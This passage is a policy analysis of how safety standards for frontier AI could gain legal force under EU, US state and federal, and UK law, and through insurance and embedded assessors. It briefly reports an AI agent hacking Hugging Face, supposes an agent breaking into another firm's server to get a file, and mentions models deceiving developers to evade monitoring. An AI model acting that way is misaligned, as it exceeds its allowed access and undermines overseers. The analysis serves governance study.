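The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to such a duty. It barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

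| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety duty | Yes, to assess and mitigate systemic risks | No, but developers must follow their own frameworks | No, but developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Role of standards | Code now, harmonised standards or common specifications later | Developer describes how it incorporates them | Similar to California |
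| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has since joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups its law with the other two as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

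### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a safety accord. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a schedule. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to set standards for controlling their models and hold board reviews in January.

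Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. State law could still make parts of the accord binding. If a developer covered by SB 53 writes the January control standards into its published framework, it has to follow them for as long as the framework includes them.

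### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What a developer would owe | Who would evaluate models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Independent verification organisations |
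| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Models that meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks a developer's models or procedures, much as a notified body checks a machine. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Rep. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026 and later developed into the FRONTIER Act, also included this kind of body. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists the term among the June draft's defined terms, next to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so the sponsors were at least considering a legal definition of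 how much mitigation is enough.

The MONITOR Act would work as a licensing system. A developer's main duty would be to get approval before releasing a model, and releasing one without approval would be illegal however safe it was. A technical standard's force would depend on how heavily the regulator relied on it when approving models.

The SAFE AI Act delegates the most. The government would write standards that models would have to meet before a company used them internally or released them, and departing from a standard would itself be a violation. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' outline also provides for civil penalties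 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

On civil liability, Hashim and colleagues single out the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair its network, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get a file it needs. Under ordinary negligence law, the second firm would have to prove that the developer had been careless. The draft seems to base the claim on the unintended action itself, which would leave less to dispute. A key question for standards is whether a developer that had met every government requirement would still have to pay.

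Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

None of the three main bills contains a broad duty like section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act. A draft that senators were negotiating in September came closer. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A court or regulator applying a duty of care would need some way to judge whether a company had acted reasonably, and a recognised standard would be an obvious candidate.

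Timing is another difference. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not bind developers until July 2028. Passage that soon is very unlikely, since the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two bills have no formal Republican backers. Even bills that get through committee can stall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

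### Would federal law override the states?

No federal statute overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, but several drafts would have done so. The June draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could cover all three laws.

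The federal text differed from the state laws it would have replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the federal text's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so developers might have had to report more near misses. But the definition left out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

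In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, it would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

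The position had changed by December, and none of the three current bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". If one of these bills passed as written, a developer would have to meet the federal requirements and still keep its promises under California's law.

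### The United Kingdom

Britain has no Act of Parliament on frontier AI models. In July 2024 the government announced that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but so far it has relied on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and has no power to stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Britain hosted with South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the promise is not legally enforceable. The general duties of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 do not exclude AI, and HSE applies them when AI affects safety at work, for example in machine controls. In principle, section 3 could also cover a British laboratory whose model endangers the public. However, HSE does not appear to have recognised any frontier AI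 standard as relevant good practice, so an inspector would have no benchmark.

### Certification and insurance

The best-known certificate for AI companies is for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of a particular model, and the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. No law requires the certificate, so its force comes from customers who ask for it and from developers who cite it in a published framework.

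Insurers have mostly dealt with everyday failures of AI products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. A business whose agent passes an audit against the standard receives a certificate and can then buy insurance for losses the agent causes. Another firm, Armilla, arranged cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot answered correctly 95% of the time when the policy began and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

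These policies make a standard contractually binding, but more on the businesses that sell or use AI tools than on the developers of the underlying models. They also cover ordinary commercial losses, which are much smaller than the catastrophes that the AI Act and SB 53 mainly address. Other insurers have moved away from the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion imposes no standard, but it may lead a business to seek a specialist insurer that has one.

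### Procurement terms

The European Commission supports a set of model contract clauses that public bodies can choose to use when they buy AI. One version turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract terms, so a supplier that accepts them has a contractual duty to the buyer to meet those requirements, even where the Act's own dates have moved.

American federal procurement has a stronger mechanism, although for a different purpose. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal contracts for large language models to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency terminates a contract because the supplier did not comply, the supplier must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. The order shows that the government can set contract terms for a model's behaviour and make suppliers pay for breaking them, but it concerns political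 bias and sets no standard for catastrophic risk.

OpenAI has also proposed using federal purchasing for safety, in a blueprint for federal rules that combines audits by outside assessors, a procurement gate and liability for severe harms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint. The institute objects that the procurement gate would have little force until CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also questions the plan to build up a market of private assessors, because with only about five frontier laboratories a government team might be faster and more independent. It thinks liability would give the other duties consequences, but the blueprint states liability as a single principle, without the workable standard a court would need.

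### Embedded assessors and what they may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside assessors continuing access to their work, well beyond testing a finished model before release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks.

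In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | Assessors publish independently |
| What can it remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
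| Can it delay publication? | No such right announced | It can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners describes METR's access better than its power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only report what it finds. If METR concluded that Anthropic had departed from its own safety framework, the finding would have no automatic legal effect, though California's attorney general could use a published report as a reason to investigate. Redactions could then make a breach much harder to prove, because the most useful details, such as a model's exact capabilities or the weakness of a safeguard, are also the ones a company has most reason to call confidential.

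Both companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December, but it is unclear whether either arrangement will fulfil that promise. The SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who would not need the company's consent for access.

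## Which of these routes could carry over to frontier AI

An embedded assessor who finds that a developer skipped a safety test can publish the finding, but the developer loses little unless a law, court or contract imposes a consequence. Six routes create such consequences for plants and machines. The European route is the closest to working for frontier AI, because the AI Act already imposes a general safety duty, and a company outside the code of practice is expected to justify its own methods. That route still lacks a detailed standard for frontier models, and the regulator has few people who could judge a company's alternative methods.

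| Route | Who chooses the standard | Who must prove what after a departure | How the standard is updated | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, process plants | HSE, by recognising it as good practice | The operator, that doing more was not reasonably practicable | HSE revises its guidance | Notices, prosecution and fines |
| Norway, offshore | Havtil, by recommending it in guidelines | The company, that its own solution meets the rules | Havtil changes its reference list after consultation | A finding of nonconformity after an audit |
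| EU, machinery | The Commission, by listing a standard it requested | The builder, that the machine meets the legal requirements | The Commission lists the new edition and sets an end date for the old one | Withdrawal, ban or restriction of sales |
| US, chemical plants | The employer | OSHA, that the employer fell outside accepted practice (it presumes so if the employer breaks a "shall" in its chosen document) | The standards body issues a new edition, which covers existing equipment only if explicitly retroactive | Citation and fine |
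| Civil liability | The parties propose one, and the court decides its weight | The injured person, that the firm was careless or the product defective, and that this caused the harm | Case by case, through experts | Damages |
| Private | A buyer, certifier or insurer | Depends on the contract, but a supplier usually has to show conformity before the sale | In the next contract or policy | Rejected goods, a lost certificate or refused cover |

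### The argument for transfer

Some writers want to give AI standards this kind of force. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers agree on which early capabilities warn of dangerous ones, that standards bodies turn the result into a standard, and that laws then incorporate it by reference. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for frontier models, points out that carmakers have ISO 26262 and offshore energy companies have regulations that require safety cases, whereas frontier AI lacks relevant standards. The case for giving such a standard legal force rests on five premises:

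1. A general legal duty exists for a standard to fill in.
2. The standard is specific enough for someone to see a departure.
3. A regulator or court is competent to judge an alternative.
4. The burden of proof falls on the firm that departs.
5. Standards bodies or regulators can replace the standard as fast as the technology changes.

If all five conditions hold, a developer would find a frontier AI standard about as hard to ignore as a British chemical plant finds IEC 61511. Fewer conditions are enough for a weaker result. The American plant rule has some force even though OSHA carries the burden of proof, and a statute that names a standard doesn't need a general duty behind it.

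### Is there a duty to fill in?

In the EU, a standard could supply the detail of the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. But a standard that fills in a duty may also enlarge it. Martin Ebers made this objection to the third draft of the code of practice in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The draft required outside evaluators to assess a model before release, whereas the Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to take part. He argued that the Commission could not lawfully approve such a text, because an implementing act may not add to the legislation.

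The final code kept a version of that requirement, so the objection still applies. The best reply is probably that a duty to mitigate systemic risks is broad enough to include getting a second opinion when a developer's own tests may be unreliable, though no court has ruled on this.

American developers can object more simply that no general duty exists. California's SB 53 requires them to keep the promises in their own frameworks and report certain incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

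Negligence law fills part of this gap because it requires reasonable care even without an AI statute. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel, applied an ordinary negligence principle to professionals who fail to use AI. What a developer owes to strangers is a separate question, but the example shows that old duties can apply to new technology. However, nobody can use negligence law to inspect a developer before an accident.

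### Would anyone see a departure?

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards on risk management. It finds that the standards are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The company frameworks name particular risks and capability thresholds, but often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. An inspector would therefore have to choose between a vague public standard and a more precise framework that the company wrote for itself.

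The next standards may not be much better. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the AI Act's standard on accuracy to help companies follow a procedure but leave the hard choices to them and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. Gornet, in a doctoral thesis, attributes this vagueness to standards bodies avoiding difficult value judgements. Their documents stay general and end up repeating the principles they were supposed to make usable.

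IEC 61508 suggests that inspectors could check compliance with a frontier AI standard even if nobody agreed on what evaluation score was safe. It leaves the tolerable frequency of an accident open, yet an inspector can easily see that a plant has missed a proof test. A frontier AI standard could similarly require a developer to run a named evaluation before release, with a stated amount of effort, and keep the results, so that an inspector could see if the evaluation was missing.

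Standards bodies have started work on standards that might do this. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join a new American project on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). NIST has been working on a testing standard since at least September 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, commented on its outline in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025).

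A dispute in California shows how much compliance can depend on a safety framework's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its published framework called for extra safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, found no ambiguity in the documents. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

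Better drafting could have settled what the framework required, but not whether the model met the condition, because OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Engineers also argue over a valve's failure rate, but they agree on what they are measuring. For premise 2, this means that a duty to run a particular test is workable now, while a duty that depends on a model's true capabilities will often lead to disputes over whether the model has them.

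### Who could judge an alternative?

The European unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when its powers were about to take effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). HSE started much more gradually, adopting IEC 61508 as a reference standard 19 years after publishing its first booklet on microprocessors.

More staff would not solve the whole problem. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still partly define what counts as safe, and that they decide which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions, so the AI Office can check whether a company followed its own criteria but cannot easily compare two companies. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without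 dictating them. This would give the AI Office something like the list of safety functions in a British safety report, but the Office would still have to decide which choices were good enough.

A regulator can judge a company's work without repeating it. HSE's assessors read the records for a few representative trips and ask questions. The AI Office has begun the same way. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions on Article 55. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that the state's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative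 technologists".

Regulators do not yet have the expertise to match their powers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the code's second draft, argues that ambiguities in the legal text give the AI Office substantial discretion. An office with wide discretion and few specialists may accept a weak alternative because it cannot find the flaw, or reject a good one because it looks unfamiliar.

Courts can rely on expert witnesses for technical knowledge. Hurwitz and Lu found that judges often admit an opinion based on a standard when the expert explains how the standard fits the case, and exclude it when the expert only cites the standard. This process is slow and works only for the case at hand, but it doesn't require a court to have its own evaluation unit.

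### Who has to prove it?

On paper, European law meets this premise, since a provider outside the code has to justify its own methods. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes an official listing as shifting the evidentiary burden. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission supervises companies that sign the code more simply, mainly by monitoring whether they adhere to it.

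American states have mostly rewarded compliance with AI standards rather than required it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Texas law that gives companies an affirmative defence if they comply with NIST's AI risk management framework or another recognised one. A company that follows none of these frameworks can't use that defence, but the state still has to prove that the company broke the law. A Washington bill would go further and presume that a company following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 complies with the statute.

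Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but the evidence is weaker than that. The decisions quoted to support the claim concern a school district and a cruise line, and Hurwitz and Lu found that courts had adopted few AI standards. An article in Lawfare says more cautiously that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as "strongly probative of negligence". This is compatible with Hurwitz and Lu's finding that such a failure is rarely enough by itself. Even where courts give standards this weight, the injured person still has to prove the case.

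*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a much larger reward for developers than British operators get for following IEC 61511. Government would license private bodies to certify developers against published technical standards. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would give developers a strong reason to follow the standard, since the private body could revoke the protection for non-compliance. However, people harmed by such misuse would have no claim against a certified developer whose carelessness was only ordinary negligence.

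AI developers know far more about their models than anyone else, just as plant operators do about their plants, and this is a good reason to reverse the burden of proof for both. The serious objection for AI is that the science may be too young to show that two evaluations are equally good. If so, a developer with a better method may be unable to prove it. The recommended test then becomes almost compulsory, and every developer shares that test's blind spots. The Norwegian form of the burden seems to fit best, because a company must document its own method but doesn't need permission to use it.

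### Can the standard keep up?

ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC review periods range from 3 to 12 years, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The first standard for the AI Act took 41 months from request to legal effect. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The standard is also not aimed at frontier AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as support for the Act's duties on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement.

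The code of practice can change faster. The AI Office will review it at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. But according to its FAQ, the Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version, and they may withdraw at any time. A developer could therefore reject a stricter version, but it would then have to justify its methods another way.

Speed also matters because early editions of AI standards will contain guesses, and someone has to be able to replace the bad ones quickly. Hurwitz and Lu observe that standards for railways and cars grew out of decades of accidents, while governments want AI standards before that experience exists.

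Law can help by keeping the duty fixed and letting a regulator change the details, as Havtil does with its yearly updates and HSE with its guidance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a way to divide this work for AI by examining, for nine safety practices including model evaluations, how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. Someone still has to enforce the move from old requirements to new ones. Machine builders won two more years to use EN 954-1, although its replacement had already been available for three.

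### Who writes the standard, and who accepts the risk?

The five premises concern whether a standard could bind developers, but critics also ask whether it should. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the European bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman, and the European Commission has had to reply to an inquiry into how it ensures transparency. Gornet agrees that large multinationals have too many seats and considerable influence. Companies have long helped to write European product standards, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on such standards.

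Some of this can be fixed. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends stronger representation for civil society and academics. The new American project has invited both, but an invitation does little for groups that cannot pay someone to attend for years. Recognition by a regulator is another check, as with Norway's guideline 070.

Even a perfectly balanced committee would have no mandate to decide how much risk of catastrophe the public must accept. IEC 61508 avoids this problem by leaving the target to others, and British ministers made the judgement behind HSE's limit for the worst accidents. No government appears to have set a comparable limit for frontier AI, and the European code lets developers choose their own acceptance criteria, so the critics are right on this point for now. Without a government limit, giving a standard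 legal force would also give legal force to a level of risk that the regulated companies chose.

### A skipped evaluation, route by route

Suppose a consensus standard recommends that, before releasing a model, its developer give it tools and several days to try to break into a practice network while outside testers watch. A large Californian developer skips this evaluation to meet a launch date and relies on its own shorter tests. It releases the model in the United States, the EU and Britain. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network.

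The EU's AI Office could act before the attack. It could demand the test records, evaluate the model itself, require further safeguards and impose a fine. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art protocols, and the consensus standard would be good evidence of what those are, but the developer would answer that its own tests were also state of the art. Because the standard would not be on the EU's official list, following it would not have given the developer a presumption of conformity, and skipping it would not settle the case. This route still lacks a listed standard for general-purpose models that names the test.

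In Britain, HSE would have no recognised standard to apply. If it had one, and the courts accepted that section 3 of the 1974 Act covers the release of a model, the developer would be in trouble. Say the evaluation costs £300,000 and the risk is near the limit of what HSE will tolerate. On HSE's scale, with £1 million for each death prevented and a ratio of ten, the break-even point is:

£300,000 ÷ (10 × £1,000,000) = 0.03 deaths

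The developer could refuse only if the evaluation would prevent no more than 0.03 deaths on average. For an attack that would kill 100 people, this means the evaluation could have at most about a one in 3,300 chance of preventing it. Section 40 would require the developer to prove such a figure, which nobody could do today. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the test to complex models in engineering, defines it as requiring only disproportion, rather than gross disproportion. At a ratio of one, the limit would be 0.3 deaths, which is ten times higher and so easier for the developer to meet.

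Havtil's rules cover petroleum, not AI, so the Norwegian route would have no effect in this case. An AI version would need a binding rule and a regulator to audit compliance. That regulator could find a nonconformity before the attack just because the developer had no document showing that its shorter tests met the requirements. This suits the case well, since a company rushing to launch has probably skipped the documentation too.

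The United States has no federal counterpart to the PSM standard for AI models. Under California's law, the outcome would depend on the developer's published framework. If the framework promised this evaluation, skipping it would be a violation that the attorney general could enforce, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. If it promised "appropriate testing", the argument would resemble the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Copying the PSM standard into AI law would be of limited help because the evaluation is only a recommendation, and a regulator following OSHA's policy would not presume that skipping it was a violation. After BP-Husky, the regulator would have to prove that the developer's own tests fell outside accepted practice, which would be difficult because the field has little accepted practice.

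The hospital could sue for negligence and offer the standard as evidence. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights expects defendants to argue that no settled standard existed at the time, and claimants to turn to the company's internal policies. Causation would be harder. Suppose there was a 0.7 chance that the evaluation would have revealed the danger, a 0.8 chance that the developer would then have added safeguards, and a 0.6 chance that the safeguards would have stopped these criminals:

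0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.34

The hospital needs a total above 0.5. Unlike a burst vessel, the model still exists, so an expert can run the skipped evaluation if the court orders access. A result that reveals the danger raises the first figure to 1 and the total to 0.48, which is still just short. If the developer's framework also promised to add safeguards after such a result, the second figure approaches 1 and the total approaches 0.6. The developer's own promise could therefore decide a claim that the consensus standard could not. But the hospital has no established practice to point to and no early right to test the model.

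Under the private route, a business customer whose contract required conformity with the standard could terminate the contract or claim damages. The hospital could do so only if it was that customer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might remain valid, because it covers the management system and not this test.

An insurer could have asked for the evaluation before offering cover, but would have had reason to only if it stood to lose enough money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to respond to most AI losses seen so far, and treats catastrophic losses as a separate problem. It argues for strict, limited and exclusive liability for developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. An insurer would then know which company was liable and for how much, and could charge a developer more for skipping the evaluation. An attack on one hospital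 would probably be too small to qualify.
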